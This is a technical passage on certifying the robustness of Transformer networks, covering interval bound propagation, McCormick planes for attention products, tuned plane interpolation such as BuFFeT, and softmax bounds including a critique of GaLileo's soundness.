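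The error also depends on the size of the perturbation set. If x lies in [−ε, ε], the widths of the output intervals are:

| ε | True width | Naive intervals | Softmax rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 0.262 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.800 | 1.910 | 1.038 |
| 1 | 1.762 | 11.02 | 2.523 |

The naive interval is 6.3 times too wide at ε = 1 and 1.7 times too wide at ε = 0.1, and shrinking ε further barely helps. A perturbation can affect the output along several paths through the computation, each contributing a derivative. Xie and Alanwar show that, as ε approaches zero, interval propagation adds the absolute values of these derivatives, whereas the true sensitivity adds them with their signs, so some cancel.

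At x = 0, the example has three paths with nonzero derivatives. The value x contributes +0.5, the numerator of p₂ contributes +0.5, and the denominator of p₂ contributes −0.25. The true sensitivity is their sum, 0.75, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values and gives 1.25. The naive interval is therefore at least 1.67 times as wide as the true range, however small ε gets. Rewriting softmax merges the two paths through p₂ into one with derivative +0.25, and the ratio of the widths then approaches 1 as ε goes to 0.

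### The two difficulties in this example

Cross-nonlinearity, the multiplication or division of two varying quantities, occurs three times in the example: in the score x·x, in the division inside softmax, and in the product p₁·x. The other score, x·1, is linear in x because its key is fixed, like every weight in an affine layer.

Cross-position dependency shows up at the second token, which is the constant 1 but whose output after attention varies with x. Its query is 1, so its scores are x and 1, and its output is

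1 − (1 − x)/(1 + exp(1 − x)),

which ranges over [0.722, 1]. Intervals with softmax rewritten give [0, 1.381].

One attention layer can spread a change at one position to every position. In a 30-word sentence with one perturbed word, all 30 rows can vary after the first layer. Every query, key and value in the second layer can then vary too, so all 900 scores involve cross-nonlinearity, including those that were linear in the first layer.

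### How the widening compounds

Now feed both outputs into a second copy of the same attention layer and read the first token again.

| First token's output | True range | Softmax rewritten | Naive intervals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| After one layer | [−0.762, 1] | [−0.762, 1.762] | [−3.63, 7.39] |
| After two layers | [−0.398, 1] | [−0.750, 3.08] | About [−1.1 × 10²⁷, 2.3 × 10²⁷] |

Both interval versions get wider even though the true range gets narrower. The naive version becomes extremely wide because the second layer multiplies the first token's interval by itself, which allows a score of 7.39² = 54.6, and then exponentiates that score.

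The rewritten form avoids the explosion by keeping every weight below 1, but it doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. When the score intervals are wide, the upper bounds on all n weights can be close to 1. If every value can be as large as V, the upper bound on the output can then approach nV, even though a weighted average can never exceed V, so the bound can get looser as the sequence gets longer.

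The rest of the encoder layer adds further repeated variables. A residual connection adds x to an attention output that already depends on x. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of all coordinates from each coordinate, so each coordinate appears twice. For two coordinates in [−1, 1], bounding the mean first and then subtracting it gives [−2, 2], while the true range is [−1, 1].

Even purely linear layers make intervals grow, because a box fits a rotated set poorly. This is called the wrapping effect. Xie and Alanwar give a two-dimensional example in which a map rotates every vector by 45° and shortens it by 15%. The true set shrinks at every step, but the smallest upright box around a rotated square is larger than the square, and the next step starts from that box. The box's radius therefore grows by 20% each time.

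Interval bounds loosen faster in wide layers. Krukowski and colleagues study random orthogonal maps, which preserve the length of every vector. Each such layer of n neurons multiplies the interval radius by about √(2n/π), or about 13 when n = 256. After three layers of 256 neurons, the intervals are about 2,100 times as wide as at the input, although the smallest box around the true output is only about 13 times as wide, however many layers there are. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) reports a growth factor of ¼√n per layer for networks with the widely used Xavier initialisation. This factor reaches 45 for the largest layer in its experiments.

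In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) trace this growth to taking absolute values before multiplying the weight matrices. For a stack of linear layers with weight matrices W₁ to W_L, the smallest correct box has radius |W_L⋯W₁|ε, where positive and negative terms can cancel in the product. Interval propagation prevents this cancellation and gives the radius |W_L|⋯|W₁|ε. The two radii agree when all weights are nonnegative. They can also agree when signs are mixed, but only for very restrictive patterns. For example, in a product of two d × d matrices without zero entries, at most 2d − 1 of the d² signs can be chosen freely. At initialisation, the ratio of the smallest radius to the interval radius falls exponentially with depth.

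Attention combines this effect with cross-nonlinearity and cross-position dependency. In experiments by Shi and colleagues, each additional Transformer layer reduced the radius certifiable by interval propagation by a factor of at least several hundred.

### Why intervals remain in use

The main advantage of interval propagation is that it needs little computation, about as much as two ordinary forward passes through the network according to Gowal and colleagues. Attention takes somewhat more, since the product rule needs four multiplications where the network needs one, but a GPU can do these in parallel. The method also stores only two numbers per neuron, whether the perturbation affects one word or all of them, while affine bounds also store coefficients.

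Interval propagation is also easy to extend to new architectures. Supporting a new operation only requires writing a rule that computes its output interval from its input intervals, without changing the rest of the verifier.

Better methods often use intervals to get the ranges that affine bounds need, because intervals take little compute. CROWN-IBP, for example, uses intervals for the intermediate layers and backward propagation only for the final output. Similarly, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi offer the interval product rule as a simple fallback for bounding attention scores.

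Intervals are most useful in training, where a program has to compute bounds repeatedly. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) report in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the best methods for training certifiable networks still rely on intervals, because training can produce weights that give much tighter intervals.

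## Bounding the product of two uncertain quantities

Affine bounds keep some of the dependencies that intervals lose. To use such bounds in an attention layer, a verifier needs affine functions that lie above and below the product of two numbers that both vary.

Products of two uncertain quantities occur in the attention scores, where queries multiply keys, and in the weighted sums, where attention weights multiply values. If each of the four heads in the main models of Shi and colleagues gets 64 of the 256 attention coordinates, a 30-word sentence needs 30 × 30 × 64 = 57,600 products per head for the scores, and as many again for the weighted sums. Bounding each product must therefore take very little computation, and Shi and colleagues derived formulas that need no search.

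### Four planes around one product

Suppose x lies in [l_x, u_x] and y lies in [l_y, u_y], where x and y stand for any two factors. Neither x − l_x nor y − l_y can be negative, so

(x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out and moving every term except xy to the right gives

xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y.

The right-hand side is affine in x and y, so its graph is a plane. This plane lies below the saddle-shaped graph of the product. Repeating the steps with the distances to the other sides of the rectangle gives three more planes.

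| Plane | Starting inequality | Bound | Sides where it touches xy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L₁ | (x − l_x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ l_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·l_y | x = l_x and y = l_y |
| L₂ | (u_x − x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≥ u_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·u_y | x = u_x and y = u_y |
| U₁ | (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ u_y·x + l_x·y − l_x·u_y | x = l_x and y = u_y |
| U₂ | (u_x − x)(y − l_y) ≥ 0 | xy ≤ l_y·x + u_x·y − u_x·l_y | x = u_x and y = l_y |

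In each row, the gap between the plane and the product equals the left-hand side of the starting inequality. The gap is zero along the two sides listed in the last column and largest at the opposite corner, where it equals the area of the rectangle. Halving both ranges therefore cuts the largest gap to a quarter.

Shi and colleagues use L₁ and U₁ for every product. The substitution rule for feedforward networks could not handle these products directly, because the "weight" on a key was a query whose sign could change. The planes' coefficients are known numbers, so their signs are fixed and the rule applies. To bound a score, the verifier adds up the d planes, divides by √d, and replaces each query and key coordinate with its own affine bound in terms of the input, using the lower or upper bound depending on the sign of the coefficient.

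Suppose the query coordinate q = 2 + x and the key coordinate k = 1 − x both depend on one embedding coordinate x in [−1, 1]. Then q lies in [1, 3] and k in [0, 2], so the interval rule gives [0, 6] for the product. U₁ gives

qk ≤ 2q + k − 2 = 3 + x,

which is at most 4. The true maximum is 2.25. The improvement from 6 to 4 comes from a partial cancellation: x raises the query and lowers the key, and the affine bound keeps track of both.

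If one factor is fixed, all four planes equal the product, so the bound is exact. When one word in a 30-word sentence changes, at least one factor is fixed in all but one of the 900 scores in a first-layer head. The exception is the changed position's score with itself, which multiplies a varying query by a varying key.

### McCormick's envelope

These inequalities are much older than Transformers. Researchers in optimisation call them McCormick's envelope, and *Enhancements of Discretization Approaches for Non-Convex Mixed-Integer Quadratically Constraint Quadratic Programming* (2023) lists all four. *On convex envelopes of bilinear terms over polygonal domains* (2026) describes them as a standard component of modern global optimisation solvers.

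The larger of L₁ and L₂ at each point is the convex envelope of xy, the highest convex function that stays below the product on the rectangle. The smaller of U₁ and U₂ is the matching upper bound. So for a single product whose factors vary independently, no convex bounds are tighter than these two pairs of planes.

A network combines many products, however, and bounding them one at a time can lose more. Boland (2015), in *Bounding the gap between the McCormick relaxation and the convex hull*, studies how large this loss can be for sums of products. A single attention score is safe, because each query and key coordinate appears in it only once. But suppose each head has one coordinate, two queries and two keys all vary in [−1, 1], and a later layer adds three of the four scores and subtracts the fourth:

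q₁k₁ + q₁k₂ + q₂k₁ − q₂k₂.

This expression never exceeds 2. Bounding each product by its own envelope gives an upper bound of 4, because at q = k = 0 the envelopes allow the first three products to be 1 and the last to be −1.

The other source of loss is that the rectangle includes combinations of query and key coordinates that never occur, because at the changed position both are functions of the same embedding. In the example above, q = 3 and k = 2 would require x = 1 and x = −1 at the same time. *Convexification of Bilinear Terms over Network Polytopes* (2023) notes that McCormick's inequalities often give weak bounds when the factors share a more complicated domain than a box.

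A verifier that propagates affine bounds also has to discard half of the envelope, because the larger of two planes has a crease and so is not affine. Liu and colleagues point out that carrying both planes through the network makes the number of planes grow exponentially. Other approaches face the same difficulty. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) encodes softmax for a convex solver but uses existing affine bounds when it verifies self-attention, and leaves tight convex bounds for the products to future work. In practice, then, verification requires choosing one lower plane and one upper plane for each product.

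### Planes with the same mean gap

Shi and colleagues choose the planes that minimise the average gap over the rectangle, weighting every point equally. They prove that L₁ and L₂ each achieve this minimum.

There is a short way to see this. The gap between xy and a plane is itself a saddle, so it has no lowest point inside the rectangle, and along each side it changes linearly. Checking the four corners is therefore enough to prove a plane sound. The average height of a plane equals its height at the centre of the rectangle, and the centre is halfway between the corners (l_x, u_y) and (u_x, l_y). A sound lower plane can't be higher than the product at either corner, so its height at the centre is at most

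(l_x·u_y + u_x·l_y)/2.

L₁ and L₂ both touch the product at these two corners, so both reach this limit. Each has a mean gap of a quarter of the rectangle's area. The same argument with the other two corners shows that U₁ and U₂ also have equal mean gaps.

(Division doesn't allow this shortcut. The quotient x/y curves along the sides where y varies, so a plane can pass the test at all four corners and still cross the graph between them. Shi and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding 1/y with two lines and then treating x·(1/y) as a product.)

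Because the two choices are tied, Shi and colleagues use L₁ and U₁. The choice of U₁ depends on the order in which the factors are written, since swapping x and y turns U₁ into U₂.

### Why the tie matters for the certificate

Return to the two-token example, where the first token is x in [−1, 1] and its score with itself is s₁ = x·x. Treating the query and the key as separate factors on the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], L₁ gives x² ≥ −2x − 1 and L₂ gives x² ≥ 2x − 1. A weighted average of two sound lower bounds is also sound, so for any α between −1 and 1,

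x² ≥ 2αx − 1.

All of these bounds have the same mean gap on the square, and both upper planes reduce to x² ≤ 1. But softmax depends on the difference between the scores, s₁ − s₂ = x² − x, and the choice of α strongly affects the bound on this difference.

| Method | Lower bound on x² | Its minimum | Lower bound on x² − x | Its minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = −1 (L₁) | −2x − 1 | −3 | −3x − 1 | −4 |
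| α = 0 | −1 | −1 | −x − 1 | −2 |
| α = ½ | x − 1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| α = 1 (L₂) | 2x − 1 | −3 | x − 1 | −2 |
| Intervals | | −1 | | −2 |
| True value | | 0 | | −0.25 |

L₁, the standard choice, does worse than plain intervals on both quantities. A verifier can avoid this by also computing the interval bound and keeping the tighter result. In the α = ½ row, the bound on the score alone, x − 1, is worse than the interval bound, but its x term cancels the −x from the other score. This improves the bound on the difference from −2 to −1 and raises the lower bound on the attention weight p₁ from 0.119 to 0.269. A verifier that tightened each score separately would choose α = 0 and miss this improvement.

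The remaining gap to −0.25 arises because the planes must hold over the whole rectangle, including points where the query is 1 and the key is −1. If the verifier took into account that both factors are the same number, it could use any tangent to the parabola as a lower bound. The tangent at x = ½ gives x² ≥ x − ¼, which makes the bound on the difference exact.

The weighted sum shows the same effect. Suppose the verifier knows that p₁ lies in [0.119, 0.881] and that the weights sum to 1, which not every softmax bound preserves. The output is then p₁·x + 1 − p₁. With p₁ as the first factor, U₁ gives

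output ≤ 0.881 + 0.119x,

which is at most 1, the true maximum. U₂ gives

output ≤ 1.881 + 0.881x − 2p₁,

which can be as large as 2.52, well above the 1.762 from intervals. With L₁ or L₂, the minimum is −0.762, which is also exact. In the previous section, it took a rearrangement of the formula by hand to get this range from intervals. Here the p₁ terms cancel without any rearrangement, provided the verifier picks the right upper plane.

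Huang and colleagues explain why the mean gap of one product is a poor guide to whether a prediction can be certified. A verifier only has to show that the margin is positive at the input where it is smallest, so what matters is the gap at that input after all later layers have acted on it. Finding that input in advance is intractable, so they leave the planes adjustable and tune them for each verification task.

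### One family of planes, found three times

All three of the methods below mix the two lower planes:

(1 − λ)·L₁ + λ·L₂, with λ between 0 and 1,

and mix U₁ and U₂ in the same way with a separate weight. Every mixture is sound and has the minimum mean gap. There is also little to gain from any other plane, because a plane that stays below xy on the whole rectangle also stays below at least one of these mixtures there.

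In the example with q = 2 + x and k = 1 − x, the upper planes are U₁ = 3 + x and U₂ = 3 − 3x. Weighting U₁ by ¾ and U₂ by ¼ cancels x and gives qk ≤ 3. This is tighter than the bounds of 4 from U₁ alone and 6 from U₂ alone, but still above the true maximum of 2.25.

The idea first appeared in an appendix to *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The paper introduced GenBaB, which is mainly a method for splitting hard problems and is now part of the verifier α,β-CROWN. The appendix notes that the best plane for one multiplication need not give the best final bound, and interpolates between the two planes with a tunable parameter. In 2026, Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues each built a method around this interpolation. The three versions differ only in how they number the planes.

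| Version | Range of its parameter α | Value that gives L₁ and U₁ | Value that gives L₂ and U₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shi, Jin and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Huang and colleagues | −1 to 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Liu and colleagues | 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two-token example uses the numbering of Huang and colleagues, and its α = ½ corresponds to ¾ in the numbering of Liu and colleagues.

### Tangents to a quadratic bound

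Huang and colleagues also propose a different construction. Let m_x and m_y be the midpoints of the two ranges and r_x and r_y their half-widths. Among all convex quadratic functions that stay below xy on the rectangle, they prove that the following one has the smallest mean gap:

xy + (r_y/2r_x)·(x − m_x)² + (r_x/2r_y)·(y − m_y)² − r_x·r_y.

Because this function is convex, every plane tangent to it lies below it, and so below xy. The point of contact can be anywhere in the rectangle, so the optimiser can adjust its two coordinates for each plane. The upper planes are tangent to a matching concave function.

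The quadratic function is tighter than a single plane, but looser than L₁ and L₂ together:

| Lower bound on xy | Mean gap |
| --- | --- |
| L₁, L₂ or any mixture of them | r_x·r_y |
| Quadratic function | ⅔·r_x·r_y |
| The larger of L₁ and L₂ at each point | ⅓·r_x·r_y |

The verifier can't propagate the quadratic function itself, though, and its tangents lose the advantage. On the square [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], the function simplifies to (x + y)²/2 − 1. If the coordinates of the point of contact sum to c, the tangent plane is

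c·(x + y) − 1 − c²/2.

For c between −1 and 1, the mixture with α = c is c·(x + y) − 1, which has the same slopes as the tangent plane and is higher by c²/2. For the score difference in the two-token example, the best tangent has c = ½ and gives −1.125, compared with −1 for the mixture. The two constructions coincide only at c = 0. In general, no tangent plane rises above the best mixture, so the mixture is at least as good for a single product. It also has only one parameter to tune, while the tangent has two.

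### BuFFeT: the choice of plane as a ReLU

Liu and colleagues reach the mixtures from another direction. They write the larger of the two lower planes as

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

The higher of the two lower planes is exactly L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁), since the ReLU adds the difference when L₂ is higher and nothing otherwise. Verifiers already bound a ReLU from below by a line α·z, with α between 0 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with this line gives L₁ + α·(L₂ − L₁), which is a mixture of the two planes. Similarly, the smaller of the two upper planes is U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂). Because the ReLU is subtracted here, replacing it with its lower line gives an upper bound.

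The BuFFeT method can therefore borrow techniques for choosing ReLU slopes. Its rule-based version, r-BuFFeT, uses CROWN's rule. For a ReLU with input range [l, u], this rule picks a slope of 1 if u is larger than |l| and 0 if |l| is larger.

This rule doesn't determine a choice here, because L₂ − L₁ always ranges from minus the rectangle's area to plus the rectangle's area over the rectangle, which makes u and |l| equal. This repeats the earlier tie in mean gap. The formula that Liu and colleagues print for the range leads to the same tie. Either their program breaks the tie in a fixed direction, in which case r-BuFFeT uses the same pair of planes for every product, or it calculates tighter ranges some other way. The measured results for r-BuFFeT are sound in both cases, but it is hard to say what produces them.

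The optimising version, o-BuFFeT, treats the slopes as variables instead of relying on the rule, and adjusts them much as training adjusts a network's weights. Ordinary bound propagation computes a lower bound on the margin for the current slopes. Automatic differentiation then computes how the bound would change with each slope, and the optimiser Adam adjusts them all slightly. These steps repeat until the bound is positive. Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound plane, so a bad search can't produce a false certificate, though it can waste time.

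Liu and colleagues plot three of these searches. In one, the slopes start at random values that give a negative bound. The bound becomes positive after about 100 steps and exceeds the bound from the fixed planes after about 600. In another, the fixed planes fail to certify the prediction, but o-BuFFeT succeeds after about 800 steps. Starting from the fixed planes would probably save many of these steps, and the paper lists this as future work.

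Huang and colleagues already do something similar. Their interpolation starts at α ≈ −0.96, almost at L₁ and U₁, and a sigmoid function keeps α within its range during gradient descent. The search can either maximise the bound on the margin or minimise the total width of the intervals at each layer. Minimising the widths gives the next layers smaller rectangles.

### How much tuning gains

Huang and colleagues compared both of their constructions with the fixed planes on models of one to three layers, trained on the Yelp and SST sentiment datasets. They perturbed one word position at a time, with 60 combinations of sentence and position for Yelp and 50 for SST. These are the average certified radii for ℓ₂ perturbations:

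| Model | Fixed planes | Tangent planes | Interpolated planes | Gain from interpolation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yelp, 1 layer | 0.3065 | 0.3179 | 0.3232 | 5.4% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 0.2109 | 0.2108 | 0.2213 | 4.9% |
| Yelp, 3 layers | 0.1300 | 0.1356 | 0.1415 | 8.8% |
| SST, 1 layer | 0.4657 | 0.4306 | 0.4680 | 0.5% |
| SST, 2 layers | 0.3291 | 0.3351 | 0.3362 | 2.2% |
| SST, 3 layers | 0.2706 | 0.2728 | 0.2786 | 3.0% |

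The gains are modest. On the three-layer Yelp model, interpolation gave the largest radius for 58 of the 60 instances under every norm. On the one-layer SST model, the results were nearly even: for ℓ₁ perturbations, the fixed planes were best on 22 instances and interpolation on 21. In theory, interpolation should never do worse than the fixed planes, since they are among its options, but gradient descent doesn't always find the best setting. The tangent planes can do worse even in theory, because L₁ and U₁ are not among them, and on the one-layer SST model they did 7.5% worse than the fixed planes.

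Huang and colleagues write in their introduction that their approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot verify, but in their results they write that it performs better than the baseline in more than 85% of cases. The first claim is about how many failed proofs would succeed at a given radius, while the second is about how often the certified radius grows, by however little. The published table supports the second claim, since one of the two new methods had the largest radius in about 86% of all comparisons. (One entry lists 54 wins out of 50 instances, but correcting it hardly changes the total.) Increasing the radius by 3% or 9% would make 85% of failed proofs succeed only if nearly all of them had failed by a small amount.

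Liu and colleagues tested deeper models. Their ten models were networks with one, two, three and six layers and a four-layer TinyBERT, with a separate version of each trained on each of the two datasets. Each model had 140 verification tasks with ℓ₁ perturbations of a single word. With one layer, BuFFeT was about level with the fixed planes on SST and slightly ahead on Yelp. With six layers, the certified radius grew by a factor of up to 1.8 with r-BuFFeT and up to 3.6 with o-BuFFeT. On TinyBERT the largest factor was about 2.7. These are the largest gains on any task, and the typical gain is smaller.

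However, r-BuFFeT certified smaller radii than the fixed planes on a few tasks with the six-layer Yelp model and with TinyBERT. o-BuFFeT did so on only one task, with the three-layer Yelp model.

Both papers found that the advantage tends to grow with depth, as expected. With one perturbed word, nearly all the scores in the first layer have a fixed factor, so the choice of plane hardly affects them. In later layers both factors vary in every score, and the rectangles are wider. Tighter planes in one layer also shrink the rectangles in the next.

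The price is time. On three-layer models, the slowest queries of Huang and colleagues took about five times as long as the slowest ones with fixed planes. The average times per task for BuFFeT on SST were as follows:

| Model | Fixed planes | r-BuFFeT | o-BuFFeT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
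| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |

Across all ten models, o-BuFFeT took between 33.5 and 96.9 times as long as using fixed planes. Each optimisation step takes about as long as one run with fixed planes, so the ratio depends mostly on the number of steps and stays roughly stable as models get deeper.

Computing time is sometimes better spent on tightening the softmax bound. At a fixed radius on the three-layer SST model, Liu and colleagues found that o-BuFFeT improved the bound on the margin by 0.463% on average, while a better softmax bound improved it by 1.182%. Using both improved it by 1.610%, close to the sum of the two, because they tighten different steps of the attention layer.

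Both 2026 papers use the fixed planes of Shi and colleagues as their main baseline. Neither reports a comparison with α,β-CROWN, which had offered tunable planes for products since the work of Shi, Jin and colleagues. The experiments show fairly convincingly that tuned planes beat fixed ones in deeper models, but they don't show whether either new program certifies more than α,β-CROWN does.

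## Bounding softmax

After using the product planes to bound every attention score, the verifier has to bound softmax, which turns the K scores in a row into K attention weights, each of which depends on all K scores. The methods below, all published since 2020, differ mainly in how much of softmax they bound at once.

They all start from the score box, the set of scores allowed when each score can take any value in its own interval. In the two-token example, both scores lie in [−1, 1], so the score box is a square. On this square the first attention weight,

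p₁ = 1/(1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)),

ranges from 0.119 to 0.881. These two constants are exact for one weight on the box, and they take almost no computation. But replacing p₁ with a constant removes its link to the input, and nothing in later layers can then cancel against it. A verifier that carries affine bounds therefore also wants a plane above p₁ and a plane below it.

### One operation at a time

Shi and colleagues split softmax into an exponential for each score, a sum, a reciprocal and a product. The sum is already affine, and the planes L₁ and U₁ from the previous section bound the product. The exponential and reciprocal are convex, so a chord joining the ends of the graph lies above it and any tangent lies below it.

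| Function on [l, u] | Upper line (chord) | Lower line (tangent) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| exp(s) | exp(l) + (s − l)·(exp(u) − exp(l))/(u − l) | exp(d)·(s − d + 1), touching at s = d |
| 1/y, with l > 0 | 1/l + 1/u − y/(l·u) | (2 − y/m)/m, touching at the midpoint m = (l + u)/2 |

The tangent at the midpoint would also be the natural lower line for the exponential, but it falls below zero when the range is wide. For a score s in [−3, 3], this tangent is 1 + s, which equals −2 at s = −3, although the exponential is always positive. If the lower lines add up to zero or less, the computed range for the denominator of softmax includes zero, and the reciprocal has no finite upper bound.

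Shi and colleagues prevent this by moving the point of contact to the left when necessary:

d = min((l + u)/2, l + 1 − 0.01).

At s = l, the tangent equals exp(d)·(l − d + 1), which is positive exactly when d < l + 1. The 0.01 keeps d strictly below that limit. If the range is narrower than 1.98, the rule has no effect and the tangent stays at the midpoint.

The rule keeps the division valid, but the resulting bounds can be loose. Scores in [−1, 1] span an interval just wide enough for the rule to take effect, so d = −0.01 and the lower line falls to 0.0099 at s = −1, where the exponential is 0.368. With two tokens, the denominator could then be as small as 0.02, so the reciprocal could be as large as 50.5. Bounding the product with a plane then gives an upper bound of about 137 on p₁, compared with 3.69 from naive interval propagation and a true maximum of 0.881.

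The chain works well on narrow ranges. If both scores lie in [−0.1, 0.1], it gives an upper bound of 0.569 on p₁, compared with a true maximum of 0.550 and a bound of 0.611 from the naive division rule. A verifier that uses the chain should also compute the constant bounds and keep whichever is tighter.

*Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), mentioned earlier for synonym substitutions, starts from the rewritten form pᵢ = 1/Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ). This form needs no product, and its denominator can't come close to zero because it contains the constant 1. The method still relaxes the exponentials first and then the reciprocal, so the second relaxation has to cover the errors of the first.

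### Curved bounds and their tangents

Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, build curved bounds on the whole softmax function, a convex one below and a concave one above. Tangent planes to these bounds are also sound, as with the quadratic bound on products, so the verifier linearises once at the end instead of at every step.

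Their bounds use the denominator D = Σⱼ exp(sⱼ − sᵢ), whose smallest and largest values on the box are D_min and D_max. The attention weight is 1/D, so it lies between p_low = 1/D_max and p_high = 1/D_min. Both of their upper bounds are weighted averages of these two constants,

w·p_high + (1 − w)·p_low,

and they differ only in the weight w:

- the exponential–reciprocal bound uses w = (D_max − D)/(D_max − D_min);
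- the log-sum-exp bound uses w = (log D_max − log D)/(log D_max − log D_min).

The logarithm is concave, so log D lies proportionally further along its range than D does along its own. This makes w smaller in the second formula, so the upper bound is tighter on every box and for any number of positions.

For the lower bounds, let C be a sum of exponentials with each exponential replaced by a chord. The exponential–reciprocal bound is 1/C, with chords drawn for the differences sⱼ − sᵢ. The log-sum-exp (LSE) bound is exp(sᵢ)/C, with chords drawn for the scores themselves. Differences range more widely than single scores, which makes their chords looser. A third version, LSE*, subtracts from every score the score whose range has the highest midpoint. The resulting differences also have wide ranges, but most of these lie where the exponential is nearly flat, so the chords stay close to it. In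 tests on synthetic data, LSE* was better when one position had more than about 90% of the attention, and LSE was better when no position had more than about 80%.

Here is how the bounds compare in the two-token example when the two scores are equal, where the true weight is 0.5:

| Bound on p₁ at s₁ = s₂ | Lower | Upper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constants | 0.119 | 0.881 |
| Lines at every step, softmax rewritten | 0.206 | 0.912 |
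| Exponential–reciprocal | 0.210 | 0.790 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.324 | 0.665 |

The second row uses the baseline of Wei and colleagues, which combines the best choices from the two earlier methods. Its upper bound is looser than the constant. The baseline has to let the lower line of the exponential fall to zero at one end of the range to keep it from going negative. The denominator's lower bound is then 1, and the bound on the weight rises to 1 at that corner. On synthetic rows of 16 scores, this upper bound was looser than the constant by a factor of ten or more when the true weight was small.

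A tangent bound is tight near the point of contact but can be useless far from it. For example, the tangent to the log-sum-exp upper bound at s₁ = s₂ is 0.665 − 0.190·(s₂ − s₁), which reaches 1.05 at the far corner of the box, even though softmax outputs never exceed 1. The constant bounds are therefore still worth keeping.

Wei and colleagues tested the tangents, drawn at the midpoint of the score box, in a CROWN verifier. They used three attention networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε. The table gives the percentage of 500 test images that each version certified.

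| Network (accuracy) | ε | Lines at every step | Exponential–reciprocal | LSE | LSE* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small (89.2%) | 4/256 | 74.0 | 83.6 | 79.4 | 84.0 |
| Small | 6/256 | 61.2 | 74.6 | 68.6 | 76.4 |
| Medium (98.2%) | 4/256 | 60.0 | 81.2 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Big (99%) | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

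On the medium network at ε = 6/256, changing only the softmax bound quadrupled the number of certified images. The gains on text were far smaller. For a Transformer trained on SST-2 film reviews, with ℓ∞ perturbations of the embeddings, all four versions certified 68.8% at ε = 0.02. The largest gain was 2.2 percentage points, from 45.0% to 47.2% at ε = 0.1, where plain LSE did slightly better than LSE*.

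No version is best on every task. Of the 4,500 MNIST tasks, LSE* certified 2,572 and the four versions together certified 2,628. A proof from any version is enough, so running all four is a simple way to certify a few more tasks.

### One plane across all the scores

Zhang, Shen and colleagues, in *GaLileo* (2024), construct a plane for the attention weight without using the curved bounds. An attention weight rises with its own score and falls with every other score. Its minimum on the box is therefore at the corner where its own score is lowest and all the others are highest, and its maximum is at the opposite corner.

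The lower plane starts at the minimum corner, where it equals the attention weight. It still needs a slope for each of the K scores. Handling all combinations of convex and concave behaviour would take up to 3ᴷ cases, so GaLileo treats each score separately:

1. Move along the edge of the box on which only this score changes, in the direction that raises the attention weight.
2. Compute the slope of the attention weight at the start of the edge.
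3. Compute the average slope along the whole edge.
4. Use the smaller of the two.

The upper plane comes from the same steps, starting at the maximum corner and moving down.

In the two-token example, this gives bounds of 0.329 and 0.671 when the scores are equal, about the same as the log-sum-exp tangents give. Unlike those tangents, the planes stay within the constant bounds over the whole box, because they start from its extreme corners.

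The paper describes the method as keeping the dependence among softmax's inputs, which earlier methods neglected, but this is true only in a limited sense. The plane has one coefficient per score, derived from softmax as a whole, so it avoids the errors that accumulate when the exponential and the reciprocal are bounded separately. However, the plane is still built for the score box, which includes combinations of scores that no input produces.

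There is a more serious problem, which is that the published planes are not always sound. Let s₁ lie in [0, 1] and s₂ in [−1, 0]. The weight p₁ is lowest at s₁ = s₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5. Raising s₁ to 1 takes it to 0.731, an average slope of 0.231, and the slope at the start is 0.25. The rule picks 0.231. By symmetry it picks the same slope for lowering s₂. At the opposite corner, the "lower" plane is then

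0.5 + 0.231 + 0.231 = 0.962,

but the true weight there is 0.881.

The upper plane can fall below the attention weight it is supposed to bound, even in an ordinary case. For a 30-word sentence in which every score lies in [−0.1, 0.1], the lowest possible attention weight is 0.0275, but the plane gives 0.0256 at that corner.

The soundness proof fails because it requires the slope along one score to be at least as steep elsewhere in the box as on the edge where the method measures it, and monotonicity does not guarantee this. An attention weight always rises in the stated directions, but its slope can shrink as the other scores change. In the first example, raising s₁ increases p₁ by 0.231 when s₂ = 0, but by only 0.150 when s₂ = −1.

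Zhang and colleagues compared GaLileo with the method of Shi and colleagues on Transformers of up to 12 layers, using the SST and Yelp sentiment datasets and perturbing one word at a time. The table shows the range of the ratio between the two methods' average certified radii across four network widths and three norms.

| Dataset | 3 layers | 6 layers | 12 layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | 1.00–1.09 | 1.16–1.38 | 1.16–1.31 |
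| Yelp | 1.13–1.33 | 1.45–2.91 | not reported |

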